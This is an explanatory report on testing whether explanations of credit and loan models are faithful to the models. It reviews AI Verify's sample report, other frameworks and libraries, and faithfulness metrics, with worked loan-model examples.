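The user also chooses the sample size. The example command for AI Verify's *SHAP Toolbox* uses 25 background rows and 25 test rows from the same credit file. The run log in the AI Verify Foundation's *PyPi package reference* shows that this file has 2,500 rows, so a chart made with the example settings would cover 1 percent of its applicants.

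The plug-in returns the feature names, the Shapley values for each sampled row, the feature values in those rows and some summary figures. It does not return a score for how well the Shapley values match the model. An auditor could check that separately using the row-by-row values and the model file. The bar chart would not be enough, since it no longer shows the direction of any effect.

### Reading the sample report

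The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page example of the report a company gets after testing. It covers an invented firm, ABC Company, whose model uses mock data to predict whether loan applicants will default. The foundation calls it a "dummy report". For much of the checklist, the answers simply rotate through "Yes", "No" and "Not Applicable", so they are not evidence of how real companies perform. The tests and the accompanying commentary are more informative.

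According to the summary page, the fairness, explainability and robustness tests, one of each, all ran successfully. Of the 85 process checks, 32 were answered "Yes", 29 "No" and 24 "Not Applicable".

Explainability gets one process check and one chart. The process check is an earlier version of 2.2.1, which covers documenting the choice of a less explainable model. The answer is "No", and the commentary warns that the company may be unable to tell stakeholders how the model reaches its recommendations. But the model's file name shows that it is a logistic regression, and Phillips and colleagues count regression models as self-explanatory. The warning is therefore misplaced, and "Not Applicable" would have been a better answer.

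The chart ranks eight features by the average size of their Shapley values: loan amount, income, age, gender, race, home ownership, prior count and loan interest. According to the commentary underneath, these features contribute 100.00% towards the model's predictions. The model has only these eight features, so the total would be 100% even if a software fault had put the bars in the wrong order.

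Gender ranks fourth and race fifth. A US lender that saw this in its own model would need to consult its lawyers, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on either ground. The advice under the chart, which is about disclosure, suggests sharing the factors with stakeholders or, if that would reveal confidential information or intellectual property, grouping them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive". A company that followed this advice could merge race, gender and age into "applicant profile", which would hide the model's use of race from outsiders.

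An annex also advises reviewing the features with the highest and lowest contributions, but race and gender are in the middle. The fairness test compares the model's error rates for two gender groups. The report has no such comparison for race because ABC Company selected gender as the only sensitive feature.

Five pages after the chart, the robustness test gives the model's accuracy as 50%, the same as a coin toss, and 26% when the software alters the inputs. The test still counts as successfully run, which means only that the software finished. The annex repeats both figures, then states that performance on the two datasets is the same. It also shows an altered applicant whose gender has changed from 1 to about 233,600, though it cautions that the method was designed for images and needs care with tables.

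An explanation of a bad model can still be faithful, and loan amount may well be the feature that most affects this model's output. But the report contains no evidence that loan amount is a good predictor of default, and a stakeholder who sees the chart without the accuracy figure could easily conclude that it is.

Nothing in the report measures whether the chart is faithful to the model. According to the annex, the test determines "if explanations can be generated for a given model", and this is an indicator of explainability. SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs to generate values, so almost any model that works on tables would pass, including one that no person could follow.

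Checking the chart would have been easy for this particular model. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Before the conversion, a feature's Shapley value is

weight × (applicant's value − background average).

If the weight on prior count were 0.5, and an applicant had a count of 3 against an average of 1, the value would be 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. An auditor could read the eight weights from the model file, repeat this calculation for every sampled applicant and compare the results with the plug-in's. The numbers would match only if the plug-in explained the total, not the probability. Most models that need a post hoc explanation have no such formula, so auditors have to test them in other ways.

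### The makers' reply

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet for users, states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and that there is "no pass or fail". The foundation expects users to refine the framework's processes, metrics and thresholds as better explainability methods appear. It concedes that explaining a black-box model's output may be impossible, in which case the company may need other measures, such as accountability and clear communication.

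It is reasonable not to set one pass mark for everyone, since a lender and a film recommendation service need different standards. The toolkit also accepts third-party plug-ins, so anyone could add a faithfulness test without waiting for the foundation to write one.

The reply does not fully answer the criticism, because the explainability test gives a company no result for which it could set its own pass mark. The fairness test returns gaps between groups, which should ideally be close to zero, and the robustness test returns a fall in accuracy, which the sample report describes as large at 24 percentage points. A company can decide how big a gap or fall it will tolerate. But in the explainability results, a long bar for loan amount is neither better nor worse than a short one. *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, an academic account on the National University of Singapore's law site,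 describes AI Verify's framework as including thresholds for acceptable values, but for explainability, users must supply both the threshold and something to measure.

### The UK framework and Veritas

Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), the UK cross-government testing community's framework for public bodies, lists three explainability activities: using tools such as SHAP and LIME, asking domain experts to review the results, and checking that users understand them. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. The framework covers generative AI and autonomous agents as well as traditional models.

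It also sets a higher standard than AI Verify or Australia's Criterion 98, because teams must test whether explanations are "accurate, complete, and useful". The three activities don't quite test all of this. SHAP and LIME produce explanations but don't check them, and users can understand an explanation that is false. Expert review is more useful, but it compares the explanation with what experts expect. In Boban's example, the team finds that one feature accounts for 40% of a model's decisions and asks experts whether that makes sense. Their answer would show whether the explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

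A department could close this gap itself, because the framework is not a fixed checklist and doesn't mandate any tools. The department would need to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, and state in advance what result would mean the explanation is inaccurate.

Veritas, a project led by Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, helps financial firms assess their AI against principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The AI Verify Foundation's toolkit now includes Veritas process checklists and, separately, the Veritas fairness and transparency assessment, which it lists under fairness. The transparency part uses methods such as Shapley values, so a bank that moved from AI Verify's general tests to Veritas would get an assessment that suits lending better but still doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful.

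### Libraries that score explanations

Software that evaluates explanations is mostly available as free code libraries for researchers and developers. IBM's AI Explainability 360 is mainly a collection of methods for producing explanations, but it also includes "proxy explainability metrics", according to Sinar Project's directory entry, *AI Explainability 360 toolkit*. These metrics estimate faithfulness from something easier to measure, such as whether features with larger attributions also have more effect on the score.

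Quantus focuses on evaluating attributions. The user gives it a model, data and precomputed attributions, and it scores the attributions on faithfulness and other properties, such as how much they change when the input changes slightly.

OpenXAI is a benchmark for comparing explanation methods. It comes with datasets (some about lending), trained models and measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. When the model is a logistic regression, OpenXAI can compare an attribution with the model's own weights, much as an auditor could have done for ABC Company. The fourth library, xai_evals, produces explanations using SHAP, LIME and other methods, then scores them.

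| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | Produces or evaluates explanations | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Model file, test data, background data; answers to a checklist | Shapley values, charts, a summary of the answers | Produces | Process checks only |
| Veritas, within AI Verify | Model and data; answers to a checklist | A fairness and transparency assessment | Produces | No |
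| UK cross-government framework | The system, with input from experts and users | Evidence the team collects, with no fixed score | Calls for both | Yes |
| AI Explainability 360 | Model and data (tables, text, images or time series) | Explanations, and some scores | Both | Accepts text data |
| Quantus | Model, data and finished attributions | Scores | Mainly evaluates | Not its main use; built around images, time series and tables |
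| OpenXAI | Model and tabular data, its own or the user's | Attributions, scores and comparisons of methods | Both | No |
| xai_evals | Model and data (tables or images) | Attributions and scores | Both | No |

A library that accepts text data may still be unable to test a language model's own account of its reasoning. It may be able to score an attribution that gives each word in a loan application a number, but a written explanation such as "I refused this application because of the missed payments" has no numbers to score.

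Even for a traditional model, these libraries mostly evaluate attributions, not the letters the bank sends its applicants. For the applicant with missed payments and a short credit history, the Shapley values of 40 and 20 were exactly right, but the letter that named both features still failed the bank's claim, because clearing the missed payments alone would have been enough. A high attribution score would not have revealed this, so the auditor also has to test the letter, or at least the rule that turns attributions into letters.

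### Whether the 2025 assurance pilot tested explanations

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how specialists test generative AI applications in real use. The foundation matched 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five were for the public or customers.

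Explanations could have mattered in many of them. The AI Verify Foundation reports that 12 of the 17 had a human in the loop. A person who has to approve or correct an AI system's output may need to know how the system arrived at it.

There is no clear evidence that any tester in the pilot examined explainability. The AI Verify Foundation's (2025) brochure about the pilot leaves it out of the top five risks tested, which were accuracy, content safety, unfair bias, reputation, and compliance or regulation. Explainability was evidently not a priority, but some of the 16 firms may still have tested it, since a top-five list omits less common tests and a compliance test could include a duty to give reasons.

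The pilot's rules may be part of the reason. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, every application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model, and every exercise had to focus on technical testing instead of process compliance. AI Verify's framework has no technical explainability test for generative AI, only the process check, so a tester who wanted to evaluate explanations would have needed a method from elsewhere.

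Some accuracy tests can be mistaken for tests of explanations. Thirteen of the applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. A tester can check whether the documents support the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without them. In ISO/IEC's terms, a passage may be a justification for the answer without having affected it.

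The guidance that followed has the same emphasis. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft starter kit for testing generative AI applications covered hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025 and is ongoing, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation expects sandbox participants to publish limited details of their work but not the test results, so even if one of them tests explanations, outsiders may not find out whether the explanations were faithful.

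## Testing faithfulness by changing the inputs

Libraries such as Quantus and OpenXAI return faithfulness scores, but an auditor has to know what a score measures before using it to judge a refusal letter. Most of these scores come from the same procedure. The auditor takes a decision and its explanation, uses the explanation to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different application, then submits that application and compares the response with the prediction. If a letter cites missed payments and high debt, the auditor might remove both from the application and expect the predicted risk to fall. Alternatively, the auditor might remove everything else and expect the risk to stay high. A letter that does well on one of these tests can do badly on the other.

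### Scoring a list of reasons

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for rationales. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Agreement with those passages shows only plausibility, so to test faithfulness the researchers altered the text and measured the change in the probability the model gave to its original answer. They took out the words in the rationale, or kept only those words:

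comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here x is the original input, R is the rationale and s is the model's score. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. A rationale that reproduces the whole score on its own has a sufficiency of zero.

The refused applicant in the loan model has missed payments (M), high debt (D) and a short credit history (C). The applicant's risk is 70 percent, above the cut-off of 40. With a clean record as the reference input, two possible letters score as follows.

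| Letter names | Risk without the named features | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only the named features | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and D | 30 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| M and C | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

The "M and D" letter scores better on comprehensiveness, while "M and C" scores better on sufficiency. Only the "M and D" letter lists changes that would get the applicant the loan, so comprehensiveness is the better guide if the letter is meant to tell applicants what kept them from being approved. Sufficiency would suit a different, also true, statement, such as "Your missed payments and short credit history are enough to put your risk at 70 percent."

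The two scores conflict partly because both are calculated from the risk rather than the decision. If they used the decision instead, with a refusal counting as 1 and an approval as 0, "M and D" would have a comprehensiveness of 1 and "M and C" would have 0, and both would have a sufficiency of 0. "M and D" would then be at least as good on both scores.

Longer letters also have an advantage. A letter that named all three features would have a comprehensiveness of 60 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible result on both, just by listing everything the model looks at. An auditor should therefore compare letters of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues address this problem when scoring attributions over whole texts by averaging over several lengths, from the top 1 percent of words to the top 50 percent, as Shanklin and colleagues explain.

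### Scoring an attribution

There is more to test in an attribution, because it puts a number on each feature. *Infidelity* is the average squared gap between the score change an attribution predicts and the change observed:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − observed fall)²

In the loan model, the predicted fall is the sum of the values for the features the auditor clears. The Shapley attribution gave M, D and C 20 points each. Clearing one feature at a time gave 0, 0 and 20.

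| Features cleared | Observed fall | Shapley prediction | Squared gap | One-at-a-time prediction | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 20 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| M and D | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| M and C | 20 | 40 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| D and C | 20 | 40 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| All three | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 1,600 |
| **Average, single features** | | | **267** | | **0** |
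| **Average, all seven rows** | | | **229** | | **457** |

If the auditor clears only single features, the one-at-a-time attribution is perfect and the Shapley attribution is poor. Over all seven combinations of features, the Shapley attribution has half the infidelity of the one-at-a-time attribution. The model and the attributions are the same in both cases, so which attribution looks more faithful depends on what the auditor clears.

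Neither average has an obvious pass mark. No set of three numbers could bring the seven-row average to zero, because the effect of clearing M depends on whether D is present. Attributing 15 points to each feature gives the lowest possible average, 143, even though those values add up to only 45 of the 60 points. An auditor who reports an infidelity of 229 should also report the 143, so that readers can tell how much of the error comes from the attribution and how much from describing this model with three numbers.

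Auditors can also get the units wrong, because the general formula multiplies each attribution by the distance the feature moved. For M, D and C that distance is 1, from present to absent. For a feature such as income in dollars, a Shapley value already covers the whole move from the reference, so the auditor has to divide it by that distance before using the formula.

*Faithfulness correlation* is less strict, because the attribution only has to rise and fall with the observed changes. The auditor picks random sets of features, all of the same size, and calculates

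faithfulness correlation = correlation between s(x) − s(x without S) and the sum of the attributions in S

across the sets S. With sets of one feature, the one-at-a-time attribution gets a perfect +1. With sets of two, it gets −1, the worst possible result, because it predicts the smallest fall for M and D together, which actually produce the largest. The Shapley attribution gets no result at either size. Its three values are equal, so all its predictions are too, and a correlation needs some variation.

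*Deletion* and *insertion curves* use only the order of the features by importance. For deletion, the auditor removes features from the most important to the least and plots the score after each step. A good order makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the auditor starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order. A good order now makes the score rise early, so a larger area is better. Below, the area is the average height of the curve.

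| Order | Deletion: risk at each step | Area (lower is better) | Insertion: risk at each step | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, C | 70, 70, 30, 10 | 46.7 | 10, 50, 50, 70 | 46.7 |
| M, C, D | 70, 70, 50, 10 | 53.3 | 10, 50, 70, 70 | 53.3 |

The order M, D, C scores better on deletion, but M, C, D scores better on insertion. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict in the same way, because deletion repeatedly removes the top-ranked features, as comprehensiveness does once, and insertion repeatedly keeps only those features, as sufficiency does once.

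Overlapping penalties like the loan model's are not unusual, even in better-behaved models. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the score. They also construct three attributions for the same output. One has the best infidelity score, another the best sufficiency and the third the best comprehensiveness.

### Three choices behind every metric

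Faced with conflicting results, an auditor might look for the one correct metric. Shanklin and colleagues argue that there isn't one, because each metric depends on three choices that the word "faithful" leaves open:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the auditor submits.
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the auditor combines the results into one number.

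They rewrite eight metrics in these terms. The table includes the deletion curve, which they treat as a variant, and the two prediction gaps from OpenXAI.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | A large fall is good | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | A small fall is good | One comparison |
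| Infidelity | Any stated set of changes | The predicted change should match the observed one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of one size | Larger predicted falls should go with larger observed ones | Correlation |
| Deletion curve | Remove features from the top down | A low score is good | Average over steps |
| Insertion curve | Restore features from the top down | A high score is good | Average over steps |
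| Prediction gap, important features | Disturb the top-ranked features | A large change either way is good | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Disturb the other features | A small change either way is good | Average |

The prediction gap on important features counts changes in either direction, so a refusal letter could score well by naming something that had helped the applicant, even though that would make little sense as a reason for refusal.

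Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choices must be justified by how the explanation will be used. They describe three kinds of grounds: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of disclosing it. They also argue that the metrics are not imperfect measurements of a single quantity. If they were, more careful measurement would bring the results together, but "M and D" scores exactly 40 on comprehensiveness and 20 on sufficiency however carefully it is measured.

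They also argue that the metrics share one idea of accuracy, since each compares a claim with the model's scores. This argument is less convincing as a general account of faithfulness, because they only consider metrics that work that way. Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the model's internal computation would not accept any of the eight as a full test. An auditor who can only submit applications and read scores cannot examine that computation, and has to settle for checking claims against the scores.

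### The Wells Fargo method

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to a method for choosing the reasons given in refusal letters. Nair, Feng and colleagues proposed the method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) while working at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

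Nair and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated credit card model that rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 25 percent. For one rejected applicant with a predicted risk of 29.4 percent, the method attributes about 60 percent of the difference from the reference to the age of their credit history and 31 percent to the number of recent credit inquiries.

The Wells Fargo method selects reasons but does not score them, so Shanklin and colleagues first work out the metric it implies. They replace different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. For each group, they record how far the applicant's score falls and what share of the letter's reasons the group contains. The metric is the correlation between the two, so a letter rates highly if groups containing more of its reasons tend to produce larger falls. With suitable weights on the groups, this metric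 ranks letters of equal length exactly as the Wells Fargo method does. They then examine two of the metric's design choices.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference profile, against which an applicant is compared, should be tied to the standard for approval, preferably near the cut-off. A refusal letter explains why the bank did not approve the applicant and is supposed to show where they fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods also uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their illustration instead uses the 75th percentile of each predictor, which gives a profile with a risk of 1.6 percent. Their applicant missed the cut-off by 4.4 percentage points, but the method explains the gap of nearly 28 points between the applicant's risk and that of the reference profile.

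The loan model shows how much the choice of reference can matter. With a clean record as the reference, the three features tie (in log-odds as well as in percentage points), so the method gives no basis for choosing two of them. The approved applicant closest to the refused one has a short credit history but no missed payments or high debt, and a risk of 30 percent. Using that applicant as the reference gives M and D 20 points each and C zero, so the letter lists missed payments and high debt. The two rationale scores also no longer conflict, because "M and D" now has a comprehensiveness of 40 against 0 for "M and C", and both have a sufficiency of 0. However, credit history drops out of the explanation because the applicant and the reference share it.

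Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

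Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that problem but fail on the loan model, where clearing M or D alone does nothing. Dividing the joint effect fairly and drawing attention to the most useful corrections are both reasonable aims, and the rules on refusal letters give neither priority. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule, and they leave the method's assessment and aggregation for future work.

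The bank's own claim about its letters doesn't involve dividing anything, because it concerns sets of features that would together have led to an approval. But if losing those 4 points were enough for an approval, correcting either factor would do, so no letter could truthfully say that its set was the only one of its size. The bank would need different wording for such applicants, such as saying that either change would have been enough.

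### How much the reference changes the answer

Many people near the cut-off could serve as the reference. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured the effect of that choice. Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and refused the riskiest 20 percent. They then compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 approved ones from just inside the cut-off, and repeated this in five separate simulations. They drew the 50 at random in one version and took those the model treated as most similar to the applicant in the other.

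Switching between these versions changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which is known in a simulation, changed it for only about 7 percent.

They describe one applicant who had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of their credit limit.

| | Random approved applicants | Most similar approved applicants |
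|---|---|---|
| Share with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of credit limit | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments (log-odds) | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of credit card use (log-odds) | −0.07 | 1.14 |

Late payments explain the refusal when the applicant is compared with the random group, but credit card use is the main reason when the comparison is with the similar group, in which everyone has paid late. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was especially large. Both columns are correct answers to slightly different questions. The random group is closer to the CFPB's first method, which averages over applicants near the pass mark. The similar group may be more useful to someone who wants to know how people with a record like theirs got approved.

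A different purpose can call for a different reference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) replaces a candidate's protected characteristics with those of the group that is hired more often, to find out whether the decision would have been different. A comparison with the average candidate would not answer this. The paper's explanations come from a simpler model fitted to the hiring system's scores. They are faithful to that model by construction, but an auditor would still have to test whether they are faithful to the hiring system itself.

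### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Every row of the loan model describes a possible applicant, but with real data, changing one feature can easily create an impossible one. Credit utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the limit, so halving it without changing the balance or the limit creates an impossible record. The model was never trained on such records, so its score for one is little more than a guess. If the score falls, the auditor can't tell from the fall alone whether the feature was important or the record was unrealistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment in which unrealistic records alone could account for an attribution's apparent faithfulness.

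The problem is easier to see with image models, because a test that "removes" part of a photograph has to put something in its place. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion curves to test more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, with replacements such as black pixels, average colours and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on the replacement.

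They also proved that this can happen with a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In an invented example, the score is 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by an average of 1 when added to a and 0.5 when added to b, so a looks more important. Someone who wanted a particular attribution method to win could choose the input change that favors it.

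Insertion curves gave much more stable rankings, but these may only show which attribution method gets the model back to familiar images fastest. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

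Researchers have proposed several remedies, and each has a cost.

**Changing linked features together** is the simplest remedy for tabular data. Nair and colleagues recommend it for strongly correlated predictors, and it can change the reasons given in a refusal letter. For one of their refused applicants, the three largest shares were 31 percent for the number of accounts 30 days overdue, 29 percent for the amount overdue and 27 percent for the age of the credit history. A letter with two reasons would have stated the same problem twice. After grouping, late payments got 76 percent and credit age 30 percent (other factors were negative), so the letter would name both. Sudjianto and Burakov also replaced linked features as a group, but did not check whether the resulting combinations of groups were plausible. This did little harm in their simulation, where the model's typical error was 0.24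 to 0.27 in log-odds on the mixed records, compared with 0.23 to 0.30 for real refused applicants.

A second model can fill the gap with something realistic, based on the rest of the input. The auditor then has to check that model too, and it may put back the information the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow and the second model fills the space with more snow, the classifier's answer hardly changes, and the snow appears not to matter. The same could happen with a loan applicant. Someone with heavy debts has often missed payments too, so the second model may replace their missed payments with more missed payments.

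Picard and colleagues instead take replacement pixels from an image generated to produce zero activity just before the model's final layer. They report that this removes more information than existing replacements that make the image equally strange. That is encouraging, but it does not establish that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct. A new replacement image must also be generated for each model.

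In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) further train a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. They then run the removal test on the copy, never removing more than it has learned to handle. To test this method, they added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so that they knew the correct order in advance. On their scale, −1 means the removal test recovered that order and +1 means it reversed it.

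| Data and explanation method | Ordinary removal test | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), GradCAM | +0.81 | −0.60 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| Larger set of photographs (Tiny ImageNet), GradCAM | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment (SST2), Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row, the ordinary test ranked damaged explanations above intact ones, and F-Fidelity mostly corrected this. In the last row, the ordinary test did not make this error. The experiment assumes that the intact explanations were good.

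A more serious problem for an audit is that the copy is not the model that refused the applicant, and the further training could change which features the copy relies on. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including the gaps when the developer first adapts a language model to its task, so the model being tested is the one in use. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. But only the developer can do this, and only before the model makes any decisions. An auditor who comes in later will usually have to group linked features and check the altered records carefully.

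### Choosing a metric

The choice starts from what the explanation tells its reader. For the loan model, it could go like this.

| What the explanation tells the applicant | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Without these factors, we would have approved you | Comprehensiveness, measured on the decision |
| These factors were enough for us to refuse you | Sufficiency, measured on the decision |
| Clearing this one factor would lower your risk by this much | Infidelity, clearing single features |
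| These numbers predict the effect of clearing any combination | Infidelity, over all combinations |
| Clearing factors in this order lowers your risk fastest | Deletion curve |

The bank's claim is a stricter version of the first row. The features named in the letter must have a comprehensiveness of 1 on the decision, and every other set of features of the same size or smaller must have a comprehensiveness of 0. This gives a clear pass or fail, which averaging the two rationale scores would not.

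The auditor can then settle the rest in this order, and should write down each choice before seeing any results:

1. Decide which output to measure. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, points out that results can depend on whether the test uses the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. For a refusal letter it has to be the model's own answer, since nobody will find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.
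2. Choose a reference input that fits the claim, and give the reason for it. For refusals this will normally be someone the bank only just approved. Choose a second defensible reference as well, and report how many letters pass with one and fail with the other.
3. Group features that can't change separately, then read through a sample of the altered applications. If a loan officer would send many of them back as errors, the scores for those applications are not good evidence.
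4. Fix the length of the explanations, because longer ones get better scores on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.
5. Decide how to combine the results. An average is reasonable for comparing two explanation methods, but it suits refusal letters less well. An average comprehensiveness of 0.95 on the decision means that for 5 applicants in 100, clearing everything the letter named would still have led to a refusal. The auditor should report that number and examine those letters individually.

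## Checking that the tests and the explanations are reliable

Suppose 95 of 100 refusal letters pass the comprehensiveness test. That result means little unless the test would have failed a bad letter and the bank's software would write the same letters if it ran again. An auditor can check the test by running it on explanations already known to be good or bad. To check the letters, the auditor can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random numbers the software uses, and see whether the letters change.

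### Random letters as a floor

The easiest control is to score random explanations. For the applicant with missed payments (M), high debt (D) and a short credit history (C), an explanation letter can name two features in only three ways: M and D, M and C, or D and C.

| Letter names | Comprehensiveness, risk (points) | Comprehensiveness, decision |
|---|---|---|
| M and D | 40 | 1 |
| M and C | 20 | 0 |
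| D and C | 20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **27** | **0.33** |

Software that picked two features at random for each letter would average 27 points. A bank that reported 27 points for its own letters would therefore not have shown that they were better than random ones, although the number might look respectable beside a risk of 70 percent. The random letters have to be as long as the real ones, since longer letters score better.

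Random explanations can also expose a faulty metric. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library of the same name and gives the formulas for its metrics. Monotonicity is supposed to show whether attributions move in the same direction as the model's output, but the printed formula leaves out the output and only compares the sign of each feature's attribution with the sign of the next feature's. Any list of positive numbers therefore gets a perfect score. The faithfulness formula multiplies the size of each attribution by the size of the change in the model's output and averages the results, so multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the score by ten. The code may differ from the printed formulas, and an auditor could check by running it on random positive attributions.

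### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. Saliency maps are attributions for images, shown as highlighted pixels. The researchers noticed that some looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95 percent of the labels, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly differ, they can't be describing what the network learned.

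The two methods that passed were gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference image and the real one, gave a mixed result. Its output still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, but almost immediately the signs of the attributions (for or against the answer) had no relation to the original ones.

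Later work weakened these verdicts. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that when a picture contains only one object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object. The maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike even if the method worked correctly. They designed tasks in which a trained network had to use something an untrained one would not pick out, such as one of two photographs placed together. Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check on these tasks.

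Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise does extremely well on the scrambling test, because the noise maps made before and after scrambling have nothing in common. They also showed that scrambling a network's upper layers leaves some of its behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the scrambling test but much better when they hid parts of the image and measured how the network's score changed.

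The test is therefore useful for rejecting a method, if the task is suitable, but not for ranking the methods that pass. The button on the bank's website that always shows "short credit history" would fail, because its answer is the same whatever model is behind it. A button that showed a random reason would pass. If the lending model has no layers to scramble, the bank can shuffle the repayment outcomes in its training data and fit the model again.

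### Removing features and retraining

When a test removes features, the model's score may fall only because the altered input is unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tries to solve this by retraining. Its procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better explanation should produce a larger fall in accuracy.

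Their network correctly classified 76.68 percent of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When a random 90 percent of the pixels were removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network, not because they lacked information.

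Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets, training five networks on each altered dataset. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two methods that combine many noisy maps, lowered it far more.

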